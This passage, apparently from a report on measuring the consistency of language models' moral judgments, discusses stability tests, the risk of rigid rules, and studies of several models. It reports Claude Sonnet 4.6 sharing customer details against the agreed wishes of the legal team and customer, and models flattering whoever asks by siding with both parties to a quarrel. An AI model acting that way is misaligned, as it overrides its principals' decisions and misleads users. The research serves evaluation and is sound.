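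| Condemns every lie | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Is influenced by the day | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A stability test only compares a respondent's verdicts on the same question, for example on Monday and Tuesday. It can detect a respondent whose verdicts depend on the day, but it can't distinguish one who considers the reasons for a lie from one who condemns every lie, because both may answer consistently. Asking about a lie told to keep a surprise party secret does distinguish them, because only the second would condemn it automatically, although some strict Kantians would defend condemning every lie.

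Haas and colleagues argue that evidence of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, for example in allocating organs for transplant. A model that gives acceptable answers for the wrong reasons may fail in a new case where those reasons and the right ones lead to different answers. For example, a model that always sides with the narrator will seem to judge well until the narrator is in the wrong.

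Snoswell and colleagues think researchers should rely less on whether a model's verdict matches a supposedly correct one, because reasonable people often disagree about moral questions. They propose evaluating consistency and reasonableness instead. Including reasonableness addresses the main weakness of measuring consistency alone, which is that a model could consistently apply a terrible rule. They also warn that a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them, so a model that gives good verdicts in a test may still act badly as an agent.

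### The risk of rigid rules

If developers reward a model for consistency, they may favour simple rules even when an exception would be right. For example, a model that always waits for a manager's approval gets a perfect stability score. If it makes an exception for emergencies, it has to recognise an emergency under every wording, and its score will fall if it sometimes fails to.

Libert and colleagues are concerned that training models on scores from their own measures could make the models rigid. They don't know whether it would, and they recommend using the scores only to evaluate models until someone finds out.

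One result illustrates this danger. In some versions of the data scenario, everyone involved agreed on what the agent should do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had such a strong tendency to answer directly that it sometimes gave the customer details even after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Across all the versions with agreement, it chose the agreed option about 72% of the time. If it always answered directly when everyone wanted that, it must have held back only about 43% of the time when everyone wanted it to hold back.

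GPT-5.4 was less stable and less decisive than Claude when the right choice was open to dispute, but it almost always chose the agreed option. Claude, the more stable model, more often kept to its usual policy when that policy no longer applied. Both results come from a single scenario, and Libert and colleagues found other models that were neither stable nor good at following an agreement.

The Google DeepMind training didn't make its model rigid in every way. After training, the model used "can", "may" and "might" more often, as well as "must" and "should". It recognised ambiguity in slightly more of the ambiguous scenarios (19.1%, up from 16.0%), and it didn't adopt a single moral theory. However, the experiment can't show what directly rewarding consistent verdicts would do.

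Even if a model's answers are more accurate when it happens to reason consistently, forcing it to do so may not help. In Huang and colleagues' study of written reasoning steps, answers that kept the same leading moral theory throughout matched the benchmarks' labels slightly more often than answers that switched at every step (63.8% and 61.8%). But when models had to use one theory throughout, their step-by-step answers became less accurate. The accuracy of answers without set steps barely changed (53.8% without the restriction and 54.0% with it). The accuracy figures under the restriction are averages over five theories, some of which may have suited the questions badly.

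### What this means for the values of more capable models

Someone who thinks more capable models hold better values can use consistency to answer the objection that the models' verdicts depend too much on wording to express any values at all. But to show that the values are better, they would also need evidence that more capable models respond more appropriately to relevant facts, question users' mistaken assumptions more often, and give more reasonable verdicts.

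Models with similar capabilities can behave very differently, which also needs explaining. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both narrators more than twice as often in the chat app as through the developer interface. They couldn't identify the cause, but the app may add instructions or other features that make the model more agreeable. If the underlying model was the same, its capability can't explain the difference.

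Making a model with bad values more consistent can make it do more harm. Suppose two people who have quarrelled each ask a model who was right, and each time it independently has a 70% chance of siding with whoever is asking. It will tell both people they were right in 49% of quarrels. If training makes its answers more predictable by raising that chance to 95%, it will tell both people they were right in about 90% of quarrels, and fewer people will hear that they were wrong.

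Consistency can improve alongside other qualities we want in a model's judgment. In the Google DeepMind study, the chosen examples made the model more consistent and also less likely to side with both narrators. So even if consistency isn't evidence of better values, that doesn't mean it makes models worse. A consistent model can also fail a test and still have values. If it reliably favours the person it is talking to, it has a stable preference, and the objection has to be that this preference is bad.
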